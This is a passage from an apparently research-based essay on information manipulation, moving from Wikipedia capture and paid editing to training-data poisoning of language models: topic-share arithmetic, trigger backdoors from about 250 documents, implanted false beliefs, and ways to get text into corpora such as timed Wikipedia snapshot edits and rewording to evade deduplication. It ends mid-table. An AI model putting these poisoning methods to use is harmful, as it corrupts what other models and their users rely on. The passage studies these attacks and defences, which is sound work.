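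The comparison covers only two main cases and relies on what people remembered years later, when they already knew the outcome. The Bosnian edition may also have been less healthy than the contrast suggests. In March 2021, Bosnian historians and political scientists began adding material with academic sources to it. They told Al Jazeera, for *Are Croat nationalists pushing a political agenda on Wikipedia?*, that administrators were deleting much of their work, sometimes within seconds. The deletions would not establish a takeover like the Croatian one, even if they had the political motive the academics suspected, but the edition's small audience did not keep it free of the same kind of dispute.

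Croatian editors had appealed to the wider Wikipedia community for years through public "requests for comment", a process shared by all the editions. The Signpost (2021) quotes the assessment's author on the "evident failure" of that system. By 2020, volunteers had removed many of the administrators and banned the worst offenders. Their successors wrote some basic rules for administrators, and one editor said it had become possible to write about minority languages in Croatia, which the old group would never have allowed. But one new administrator still had little time for anything except dealing with vandalism.

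Editors on Azerbaijani Wikipedia made a similar complaint. They accused administrators of abusing blocks, using fake accounts and making decisions in WhatsApp and Facebook groups, while articles on the Armenian genocide were systematically slanted. The complaint ended in 2019 with the removal of one administrator, though a steward acknowledged that the deeper problems remained.

### Paid and partisan editors

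On busy articles, people with an agenda have to be more careful. Qatar hired the London public relations firm Portland Communications after winning the right to host the 2022 football World Cup, when it faced heavy criticism over the deaths of migrant construction workers. In January 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* that, according to six former Portland employees, Qatar had asked the firm to change the country's Wikipedia page so that readers would not immediately see the worst. Other editors had caught Portland editing Wikipedia before, so this time, the Bureau reported, the firm paid a middleman.

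The Bureau's reporters compared versions of the pages and found that the editors had added qualifications to bad news or buried it under more flattering material. Some edits obscured mentions of a major terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. Alberto Fittarelli of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, told the Bureau that small, gradual changes tend to last longer. An editor with Qatar on a watchlist would probably undo the deletion of a whole section on labour rights, but might let a new qualifying clause stand.

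Wikipedia's terms of use forbid undisclosed paid editing. Portland denied the allegations and said, in a statement to the Guardian that The Jerusalem Post quoted, that it had no relationship with the alleged middleman and followed the guidelines of all social media platforms. The evidence against the firm consists of anonymous former employees' accounts and a record of edits. The record shows what changed on a page but not who paid for the changes, so the link to Portland depends on the former employees' accounts.

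Claire Wilmot, the Bureau's reporter, defended Wikipedia in a follow-up article, *To put it simply, it’s hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia*, after Elon Musk had used her investigation for what she considered his own purposes. The edits are consistent with her view. Unlike Zhemao, who invented an entire war, the paid editors she investigated mostly changed the order and emphasis of true statements.

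Partisan editors can work unpaid for years. In *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023), the historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein accused a group of committed editors of spending a decade promoting a Polish nationalist version of the Holocaust on English Wikipedia. They wrote that the group had played down Polish antisemitism, exaggerated how much Poles had helped to save Jews, and insinuated that most Jews supported Communism.

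Their evidence came from dozens of articles and hundreds of behind-the-scenes pages, including talk pages, noticeboards where editors ask for help, and arbitration cases, according to The Panther (*Two university professors uncover decade of corruption in Wikipedia’s historical accounts*). Grabowski told Haaretz that he was shocked by how few people it had taken (*New research documents how Wikipedia distorts the Holocaust*). He told the University of Ottawa that hundreds of thousands of people read the disputed articles each month and that the group made it practically impossible to correct them (*Wikipedia’s Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*).

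Historians have written a great deal about the Holocaust in Poland, and the encyclopedia's articles on it had plenty of readers. But few editors knew the historians' work and were willing to argue about it on talk pages for years. A historian who corrects an article and sees the correction removed can fight over each sentence or give up. If most give up, the remaining editors can call their version the consensus.

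The accused editors rejected the charge, arguing that Grabowski and Klein had misrepresented their edits and chosen examples selectively. Nathan TeBlunthuis, who reviewed the essay in the research newsletter (TeBlunthuis, Konieczny and Bayer, 2023), accepted the historians' main point that English Wikipedia had been presenting systematically misleading information. The historians' claim that the distortion was intentional is harder to establish than the distortion itself, because page histories show who added a sentence and who defended it, but not whether those editors sincerely believed it.

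The Arbitration Committee opened a case of its own soon after the essay appeared and barred some editors from the subject in 2023. Because the committee rules on how editors behave, not what articles say, it left the historical dispute to the remaining editors, under the same rules as before.

### What a new article can change

Control of a rarely read article matters little unless someone acts on what it says. In *Trial by Internet*, Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) tested whether people do, using Irish Supreme Court decisions, few of which had Wikipedia articles. Law students wrote articles about a set of decisions, and the researchers published a randomly chosen half of the articles on Wikipedia and held back the rest for comparison.

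Judges then cited the decisions with published articles more often than the others. The researchers had chosen at random which decisions would get articles, so a case's importance did not affect whether it had one. The increase came mainly from the High Court, a lower court whose judges must follow the Supreme Court's precedents. The wording of judgments also moved closer to that of the articles, which suggests that someone was reading them closely, who may have been the judges, their clerks or the lawyers who argued the cases.

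The students were trying to inform people, and the experiment did not test whether judges would repeat a false claim. But a lawyer with a stake in one of those precedents could have written the article instead, and many of the precedents had no earlier article for anyone to defend.

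## Share of the topic and share of the corpus

A contributor's corpus share is their text as a fraction of the whole training corpus, and their topic share is their text as a fraction of everything in the corpus on one topic. Corpus share can be close to zero while topic share is close to 100%. For example, a Wikipedia article about a minor court decision is a tiny part of the corpus, but it may be most of what the corpus contains about that decision.

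### From one share to the other

Suppose one contributor wrote a fraction *e* of the corpus, all of it on one topic, and the topic makes up a fraction *p* of everybody else's text. Everybody else wrote 1 − *e* of the corpus, so their text on the topic comes to (1 − *e*)*p*. The contributor's topic share is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*p*)

If *e* is one in a million (0.000001) and *p* is one in ten million (0.0000001), the topic share is about 91%. When *e* is tiny, 1 − *e* is almost 1, so the result is very close to *e*/(*e* + *p*) and depends only on the ratio of *e* to *p*. A contributor therefore gets half of a topic by writing as much about it as everybody else put together, however large the rest of the corpus is. A contributor with one millionth of the corpus would have these shares of topics of different sizes:

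| Topic's share of everybody else's text | Contributor's topic share |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 91% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% |

The same calculation works with documents. If a corpus of 10 billion documents includes 40 honest ones about a small town and 60 more from a single contributor, that contributor wrote 6 billionths of the corpus but 60% of the documents about the town.

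Real corpora contain topics this small. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimates how many documents support disputed medical claims in Dolma, an open training corpus of about three trillion tokens. About 46,000 documents supported a link between vaccines and autism, which was 31% of those on the subject. Only about 330 supported magnet therapy for arthritis, but they were 66% of the documents on that subject. By these figures, about 160 new documents that doubted magnet therapy would lower its support to half, while raising support for the vaccine claim to half would take about 56,000 new supporting documents. The documents come from many authors, so the estimates show how small a topic can be, but not how much of it one contributor controls.

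### Proportional bounds

A proportional bound is a rule meant to keep each contributor's influence proportional to their share of the whole corpus. The simplest version is a cap on the share of documents that any one contributor may supply. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, a cap of 0.001% would allow each contributor 100,000, far more than the 60 that the contributor in the example needed.

A lower cap does not solve the problem. To hold the contributor to a tenth of the text about the town, the developer would have to accept no more than four documents from anyone, and would lose nearly all of Wikipedia and of every newspaper. Even Wikipedia is a small part of a modern corpus, and it supplied less than 0.1% of the tokens for the open model OLMo 2, according to *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). A cap of 0.1% would therefore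 not exclude any of Wikipedia, including any article that a single editor controls.

More elaborate rules have the same weakness if they limit a contributor's average influence. Suppose a contributor's influence on a model's answers about each topic equaled its share of the documents on that topic. The town takes up 100 of the 10 billion documents, or one hundred-millionth of the corpus, and the contributor has 60% of the influence there and none anywhere else. Averaged over the corpus, that influence is 0.6 × 0.00000001, or 6 billionths, which equals the contributor's corpus share. The contributor therefore complies with the rule while supplying most of the model's information about the town. Sixty documents scattered over 60 heavily covered topics would give the same average but hardly affect any answer.

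### How often a model must see a fact

Sixty documents can shape an answer only if the model learns something from them. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2022) compared models' answers to trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in their training corpora. For a question about where Dante was born, the relevant documents were those that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant documents to above 55% on questions with about 10,000.

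People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted about 30% of one corpus, all the documents relevant to a sample of questions, and retrained a model on the rest. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that used to have many relevant documents but hardly changed on those that used to have few, because the original model had done badly on them too. The document counts are rough, since only a third of the 300 documents the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

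They also found that five corpora tended to have few relevant documents for the same questions. When they ranked the questions by number of relevant documents, the rank correlations between corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. A topic that is a data void in one developer's corpus is therefore probably a void in another's.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, continued the training of partly trained OLMo models and inserted invented passages, such as one about the fortieth government of Mars. Each time a model was trained on one of these passages, the probability it gave to the right words jumped, then fell as training moved on to other text. A model can build up knowledge of a fact if the fact appears again before the last gain has disappeared. Chang and colleagues call the longest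 interval that allows this the learnability threshold.

For the OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, the researchers estimated that a gain would disappear after roughly 70 billion to 1 trillion tokens. If each document in the example has 1,000 tokens, the whole corpus has 10 trillion. The model would be trained on one of the 60 planted documents about every 170 billion tokens and one of the 40 honest documents every 250 billion. Both intervals are within the estimated range, so the model might learn both versions, only one or neither. The estimate is a long extrapolation, because the researchers followed the training for only about 10 billion tokens. They warned that the real threshold probably varies from fact to fact. They also measured only probabilities and didn't check whether the models would state the facts when asked.

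Later experiments counted exposures, the number of times a model is trained on a fact. In *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), models rarely learned facts after eight or fewer exposures. They reached the recall levels the researchers tracked after about 10 to 100 exposures, and needed more when the facts appeared in natural text. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), the accuracy of 360-million-parameter models on invented facts rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. But *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models learned some facts that occurred one to ten times and forgot others that occurred more than a thousand times.

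A language model may fail to learn a fact that it has been trained on thousands of times if the fact makes up too small a share of the training text. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies with web text in different proportions. A small model, with 70 million parameters, was trained on each biography about 3,000 times but learned almost none of them, because biographies made up only 20% of its text. A model with 410 million parameters also learned almost nothing when the share was 30%, but got 80% of the facts right when the share was 40%.

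Gu and colleagues explain these jumps by the limited capacity of a model, which training has to fill with whatever lowers the average penalty most. Storing one more bit about a fact that occurs with frequency *f* lowers the penalty by about *f*. The same bit could instead go towards general patterns in web text. If the penalty on web text falls with model size *M* as *C* + *A*/*M*ᵅ, where *C*, *A* and α are constants, one more unit of capacity lowers it by α*A*/*M*ᵅ⁺¹. An ideal learner would therefore store the fact only if

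*f* > α*A*/*M*ᵅ⁺¹

Larger models have already captured the most useful general patterns, so they have room for rarer facts. In the experiments, the threshold frequency was roughly proportional to *M* to the power −1.15, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare. Gu and colleagues found a similar decline in most of the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models they examined, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact occurs.

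A contributor gains less from this than it seems, because developers usually train larger models on more text. If the model and the corpus both grew tenfold, a claim that had needed 60 documents would still need about 42. This small change is consistent with tests in which about 250 planted documents gave models of very different sizes the same hidden behaviour.

Recent models may hold most of the facts that older ones missed. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that GPT-5 and Gemini 3, two leading models of 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts in its benchmark. Many of their errors came from failing to recall a stored fact, especially a rare one, and the models recalled a good part of these facts when given time to reason. A planted claim might also go unused until a question or longer reasoning leads the model to recall it. But the benchmark may contain few facts as obscure as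 the founding of Harrold-Oklaunion, because somebody had to know the facts to write the questions.

### Filling a void in training and in search

These thresholds make a void harder to fill through training than through search. For a chatbot that searches the web, a single page about Harrold-Oklaunion may be enough to fill it. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy depended much less on the number of training documents when a model was also given retrieved documents. In training, one page among 10 billion documents would probably have no noticeable effect. A manipulator would need to publish dozens or hundreds of pages and get them past the developer's filters. They could not tell whether the pages were enough until the next model came out.

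When a model has not learned a fact, it may guess. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes two reasons. A rare fact adjusts the model infrequently during training, so adjustments from more common material tend to overwrite its effects. The model can also often get a lower penalty by predicting something generic than by predicting the rare truth. For example, it may predict that a person born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. If a manipulator publishes too little about a town, the model may therefore still describe it like any other small town in Texas.

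The threshold also works against honest authors. If a model needed 50 exposures to learn who founded a town, it would learn the false version from the contributor's 60 documents and nothing from the honest authors' 40. The contributor would then have supplied everything the model learned about the founder while writing only 60% of the text.

Correcting the model later may be difficult for the same reason. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), researchers gave existing models further training on updated facts. The best predictor of whether a model learned an update was how often the subject had appeared in its original training, and for several rare subjects no model ever learned the update. Planting a falsehood about a rare subject at this stage may be difficult too, since further training can fail to replace what the model already learned, whether true or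 false.

### Poisoning one group of examples

Researchers studied data poisoning aimed at small groups of inputs before chatbots became popular. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) asked whether an attacker could corrupt a program's output on one group of inputs without affecting the rest. They worked with classifiers, which sort inputs into categories rather than write text. Their attacker picks a group, such as similar film reviews, and adds training examples that resemble it but have the wrong label. In a training set of 25,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, adding 126 pictures, or about 0.5%, raised the error rate in one group to 74%. Accuracy on other pictures stayed about the same.

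Jagielski and colleagues set the number of added examples relative to the size of the group, so their results also roughly test topic share. The table shows the average increase in the error rate, in percentage points, for the five worst-affected groups. It covers the larger models in the study.

| Attacker's share of the group's examples | Animals and vehicles | Faces, sorted by gender | Film reviews, positive or negative |
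|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 29.4 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 61.6 | 38.5 | 12.9 |
| 67% | 62.7 | 43.2 | 30.3 |

The attacker did more damage with a larger share, but not in proportion to it. A share of one third caused serious damage with pictures but almost none with film reviews, which are the closest of the three to a language model's training text. These results are for the worst-hit groups, and many others were damaged less. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023), a follow-up, found that groups still differed widely in vulnerability when the attacker used stronger methods, so a group's size alone is not enough to predict how easy it is to corrupt.

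Jagielski and colleagues also proved a theorem about classifiers that label each group using only the examples in that group. If there are *n* training examples in *k* groups, an attacker can find some group where adding at most *n*/*k* examples will change the classifier's output more often than not. If the smallest group makes up a fraction *w* of the data, adding fewer than 2*wn* examples will very probably be enough. For a group of about 100 examples, this means adding fewer than 200, whether the dataset contains ten thousand or ten billion.

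The theorem supports the arithmetic of topic share only for programs that keep groups apart, and neural networks may do this only partly. Even when the attacker added two bad examples for every good one, no group's accuracy fell to zero. A language model can also be wrong in more ways than a two-label classifier, and it may learn a claim from its training text without repeating it or treating it as true.

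### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every document once and gives each the same weight, but developers usually remove duplicates before training. If the contributor's 60 documents are copies of one page, deduplication leaves one copy alongside the other 40 documents and reduces the topic share from 60% to 2.4%. A contributor can avoid this by rewording each copy, which language models have made easy. Rewording may also help a model retain the claim, since Chang and colleagues found that models tended to forget repeated passages faster than paraphrased ones.

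Deduplication can even help the contributor. The honest documents about a small town may include many near-copies, such as one news agency story on ten websites. If deduplication reduced the 40 honest documents to four and kept all 60 planted ones because they were all different, the contributor's share would rise to 94%.

Developers also give some sources more weight by showing their text to the model several times. If they repeated each of the 40 honest documents five times, the contributor would have 60 out of 260 exposures, or 23%. Repetition protects the town only if the honest documents are in the favoured sources and the contributor's are not. Somebody who controls a Wikipedia article benefits when developers give Wikipedia extra weight.

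Experiments by Gu and colleagues show how much such processing can matter. They took a set of biographies that a model had failed to learn and added very short versions, which stated only a name, birth date and occupation. When the short versions added 10% to the length of the set, the model learned four times as many facts, and at 30% it learned 20 times as many. The full and short biographies together took up the same share of the training text as the original set had, but each fact occurred more often.

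Throwing text away could have a similar effect. In another experiment by Gu and colleagues, a model trained on all the biographies learned almost nothing. A model trained on a random 56% of them, repeated more often, answered about 40% of the questions correctly, but one trained on 62.5% of them answered almost none correctly. A contributor who does not know how a developer will process the corpus cannot calculate how many documents will be enough.

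A model can also draw on related topics. Its training data may contain nothing honest about a particular Texas town, but it contains thousands of descriptions of other Texas towns. Those descriptions are evidence against a false claim that the town has an underground railway, but not against a false claim about who founded it, because the founders of other towns don't indicate who founded this one.

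*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested whether an answer's share of the training text alone determines which of two answers a model prefers. The researchers trained models on problems that each appeared twice, once with the correct answer and once with a false one. If models only matched frequencies, they would prefer the correct answer half the time. A model with 86 million parameters preferred it 59% of the time when the errors were random, but smaller models did no better than chance. The larger model probably preferred correct answers because they followed rules it could learn.

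That advantage depended on the errors having no pattern. In larger models, the researchers' measure fell from 5 points above the neutral level to 7 points below it when unpredictable errors were replaced with ones the model could learn to predict. The models still gave the correct answer more probability than the particular false answer in the training text. A contributor who tells one consistent story is closer to the case of predictable errors. With an arbitrary fact, such as a founder's name, a model may have no rule that favours the truth.

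### Where a topic ends

If a cap on corpus share does not protect small topics, a developer might limit a contributor's share of each topic instead, but would first have to decide what counts as a topic. The example treated all 100 documents about the town as one topic, but perhaps only two of the 40 honest documents mention who founded it, while all 60 planted ones do. The contributor would then have 60 of the 62 documents about the founder, or 97%, but only a tiny share of the documents about Texas.

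Counting the documents that name a subject does not show how many of them state a particular fact about it. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* suggests that studies like that of Kandpal and colleagues may have overestimated how many exposures a fact needs, because many documents name a subject without stating the fact. A limit on topic share would have the same problem. A developer who counted documents that name the town would find 40 honest ones, but 38 of them do not correct a lie about the founder.

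Language also complicates the count. Badhe and colleagues point out that knowledge can be thinly covered because of its language, culture, specialist field or date. A festival may have thousands of pages in English and three in the language of the people who celebrate it. A developer would have to decide whether these are one topic or two, which depends partly on how much of what a model learns in one language carries over to the other.

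Attackers can define the target group in whatever way suits them. Jagielski and colleagues include in their definition of an attack a filter, a rule that decides which inputs belong to the target group. They defined some groups by recognisable labels, such as education, race and gender in census data, and others with software that clustered similar examples. *Fragile Giants* (2024) also used a model's internal representations for clustering. On the census data, errors rose by an average of 36.7 points in the five worst-hit clusters, compared with 19.5 for the labelled groups. A developer who sets limits by headings such as "towns in Texas" may therefore miss the groups that attackers target.

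Even a topic as large as basketball contains questions with a single source, such as the score of a school game that only one local paper covered. An honest local historian may be the only person who has written about the founding of a small town. Her share of that topic is then 100%, and a rule against any source supplying more than half of a topic would exclude everything she wrote about it.

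## Documents planted in training data: what tests have found

A few dozen documents could be most of what a corpus contains about a small town, but a model might not learn anything from them. Researchers have tested whether models do by planting documents in the training text of their own models and comparing these with models trained on clean text.

### A few hundred documents and a trigger

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests up to that time. The researchers, most of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They tried to give each model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular string of characters,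 called the trigger. In these tests, the behaviour was writing gibberish after the trigger.

Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest got 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the text at random. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

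To measure the effect, the researchers compared the perplexity of what a model wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average penalty, −log *p*, so it is very high for gibberish, in which nearly every token is improbable. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The increase was above 200 at every model size with 250 planted documents, but the attack failed with 100.

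The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. In this test, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training text. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to attack because developers train them on more text.

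The trigger helps to explain why extra clean text gave no protection. A backdoor stays hidden only if its trigger almost never occurs in ordinary writing, so the clean documents presumably contained nothing about what should follow it. The trigger is in effect an artificial data void, where the planted documents have a topic share of about 100% however much clean text the developer adds.

A larger corpus may also contain more honest documents about a real subject, so a contributor would have to publish more to keep the same share of documents on that subject. The finding applies best to subjects that nobody else covers, such as a newly invented supplement.

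It is also uncertain whether 250 documents would be enough in a much larger corpus. The 13-billion-parameter model's training text had about one planted document per billion tokens. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens would have one per 40 billion. Chang and colleagues' rough estimate suggests that a model might still learn from documents spaced that far apart.

Souly and colleagues then tested variations of the attack on a smaller scale. They took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training on text that included planted documents, which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The planted documents made up between 0.1% and 5% of the text, and success again depended mainly on how many of them the model had been trained on. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied between runs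 for reasons the researchers could not explain. The number of planted documents was also the main factor when they gave finished chatbot models extra training that taught them to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

All these results concern how a model behaves. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also examines behavior, asking whether text planted on the web can make a software agent take a harmful action even after all its later training. None of the documents in the gibberish test stated a false fact, and the gibberish did not have to displace a correct answer. The test therefore does not show whether a few hundred documents could make a model name the wrong founder of Harrold-Oklaunion.

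### False claims about familiar subjects

A year earlier, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had planted false claims as well as backdoors. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from planted documents, then turned the models into chatbots with the usual later stages of training. Most earlier researchers had planted material only in the data for these later stages, which outsiders can rarely reach, so it was unclear whether the effects of anything planted in the original corpus would survive later training.

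The false claims were comparisons. In 50 factual comparisons, the planted text always favoured the wrong answer, for example that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. In 50 product comparisons, it favoured one of two products, chosen at random, such as HP printers over Epson ones. The claims needed no trigger, so they could affect anyone who asked.

After the chatbot training, the models still favoured the planted answers when the researchers reworded the questions. The largest model replied that Texas was slightly smaller than California and invented figures for both areas, although Texas is more than one and a half times as large. The planted text had changed factual answers as well as opinions about printers. But the main measure was whether a model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative, which is a lower standard than stating it unprompted.

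One of the three backdoors, meant to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests, did not survive safety training. The poisoned models ended up no less safe than clean ones. Safety training includes many harmful requests, so it works directly against such a backdoor, but it probably includes very little about facts such as the length of the Yangtze. Zhang and colleagues suggested another possible reason, which is that their models were trained on only about 5% of the full corpus and may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful reply.

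Texas and the Nile are not data voids, but the researchers planted a great deal of text about them. At 0.1% of the corpus, the planted text came to 100 million tokens, or about a million for each of the 100 comparisons if they divided it evenly. A corpus may contain a lot of material about Texas and still have much less than a million tokens on whether Texas is smaller than California. The researchers tried smaller amounts only with the gibberish backdoor, which survived at 0.001% of the corpus, so the test does not show how little text would be enough to change a factual answer.

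Alber and colleagues (2025) tested a much smaller amount of false text in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile, a popular open corpus, with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. In one version, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers spent five dollars generating 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with these articles raised harmful content by 4.8%.

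This result is about facts and is closer than the gibberish test to what a supplement seller might want. It also shows how much less a contributor can achieve on a well-covered topic. The two thousand articles were eight times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish, but they raised harmful content by only a few per cent. The same number of articles about a rare disease would make up a larger share of their topic and probably have a larger effect, although the vaccine figure is not enough to confirm this.

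### Which false facts take hold

A model may repeat a planted claim when asked directly and ignore it everywhere else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models take in false facts. For each of 24 false facts, they separately gave Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished chatbot model, further training on 40,000 invented documents that supported the fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The invented documents imitated news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and averaged about 500 tokens.

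The researchers then looked for three signs of belief. First, they checked whether the model used the fact in related tasks. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Second, they checked whether the model kept the belief when challenged. They told it that its training had included something false, or had another model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

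The third sign came from probes, which are simple classifiers that try to sort true statements from false ones using the numbers a model computes while processing each statement. In the strictest test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model with 8 billion parameters and trained probes to find the false ones.

| Type of false fact | Example | Survived challenge? | Could probes detect it? |
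|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly | No |
| Event before the training text ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | Yes |
| Gross error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

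When challenged, models often defended the false claims with details from the invented documents. Longer reasoning made little difference. When the researchers implanted the cake temperature in Qwen3-32B, which is trained to reason before answering, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but it still settled on 450°F. Models were less consistent about the gross errors. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the mistake in a passage.

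More plausible falsehoods were easier to implant. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer before any extra training predicted the strength of the implanted belief, with an *r*² of about 0.6 on most measures. For recent events, some of the apparent success came from plausibility alone. The researchers had picked surprising real events and claimed that they had not happened, so a model with no knowledge of the news already tended to favour the false version.

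Slocum and colleagues did not vary obscurity separately from plausibility, so their results only partly show whether obscure facts are easier to implant. The recent events were among the easiest to implant, and they come closest to a data void because the model's earlier training text could not contradict them. A false founder for Harrold-Oklaunion would be both obscure and plausible, while an underground railway there would be obscure but implausible. Obscurity probably helps because less existing text contradicts the claim, but it probably does not make an absurd claim more believable.

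Planting a false belief also took more text than planting the gibberish backdoor. The researchers tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and models usually began to favour the false fact somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. The test conditions made this easier, because the model was trained on the false documents last and they made up half the text. In an ordinary corpus they would be scattered among trillions of tokens. But most of the false facts had to displace something the model already knew, which made them harder to plant than a claim in a true data void. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a poor estimate of how many it takes to plant a false belief, and could be too high or too low.

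The researchers also rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, fictional ones, or none. Which version they used made no difference to how well the false fact took hold. If the same is true of original training, a health agency's name on a page would not by itself make a model more likely to repeat that page's claims than a supplement seller's.

Telling a model the false fact in its instructions had a weaker effect. The model used the fact in its work but often abandoned it under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar difference. The researchers trained 25 models on 10,000 documents each and compared them with a model trained to accept whatever facts its prompt supplied. Beliefs from the prompt held up less well under repeated challenges. These results suggest that a user might talk a chatbot out of a false claim more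 easily if the claim came from a retrieved page than from training, although neither study used retrieved pages.

### Getting text into a corpus

All of these experimenters controlled the training text, but an outsider has to get documents into it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how easily an outsider could do this. They looked for weak points in ten image datasets and in Wikipedia, without planting anything.

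The image datasets listed web addresses and left users to download the pictures. Some of the domains had expired, so anyone could buy one and serve different pictures from the same address. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, for $60. They searched for signs that somebody had already done this and found only a speculator who had bought a domain and filled it with advertisements. The weakness matters less for text corpora built from stored copies of pages, since buying a domain later does not change the copies.

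Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles, known as snapshots, because it forbids developers to crawl the live site. In 2022, it made them on a regular schedule, so an attacker could predict roughly when a given article would be copied. A false edit made shortly before then would stay in the snapshot even if another editor removed it from the site within the hour. From 18 months of edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in this way. They added that blocks and limits on editing would probably have stopped anyone from altering that many.

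The same estimate for 35 other language editions of Wikipedia ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the editions were easier to poison than the English one. Developers also depend more on Wikipedia for training data in languages other than English. For example, Google trained the multilingual version of BERT, an early language model, entirely on Wikipedia articles in 104 languages.

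The researchers reported the weaknesses before publishing. Six of the image datasets now include digital fingerprints of the original pictures, so downloaders can reject any picture that has changed. This check also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one older dataset, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million pictures still online matched the originals.

For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back so that trusted editors could correct it before release. They estimated that a one-day delay would catch about 90% of the edits that editors eventually undo, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. They acknowledged that attackers could turn to less active articles or to languages with fewer moderators. Neither defense would help much there. Zhemao's invented Russian history stayed on Chinese Wikipedia for years,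 so any snapshot from that period would have included it.

Wikipedia's share of training data varies widely. According to Carlini and colleagues, it supplied more than 75% of the words used to train the original BERT but only 1.5% of The Pile. Zhang and colleagues put it at 4.3% of the data for the open model OLMo. Assuming an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, they estimated that up to 0.27% of the corpus could be poisoned through Wikipedia alone. The 4.3% is probably much too high. OLMo's corpus, Dolma, has about three trillion tokens, so 4.3% would be about 130 billion tokens, while English Wikipedia has only several billion words. Gu and colleagues give a more plausible figure of less than 0.1% for OLMo 2.

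If Wikipedia made up 0.1% of the corpus, the most an attacker could poison through it would fall to 0.0065% of the corpus, still about 40 times the share that gave the 13-billion-parameter model its backdoor. Zhang and colleagues also point out that developers often give Wikipedia extra weight.

### Ratings from a single user

Ordinary users can also contribute to a model's training, because many developers let people rate a chatbot's replies as good or bad and use the ratings in later training. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who steers an open model towards a false statement and then rates that reply highly. They worked mainly with Zephyr-7B-beta, a chatbot model with 7 billion parameters. In their standard test, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 ratings, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback.

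One of the false statements described a "wag", an animal the researchers had made up. Others were plausible financial headlines. In a separate test, the attacker rewarded code that skips a security check when it connects to a website. The table shows how often the model gave the planted answer after training.

| Planted content | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
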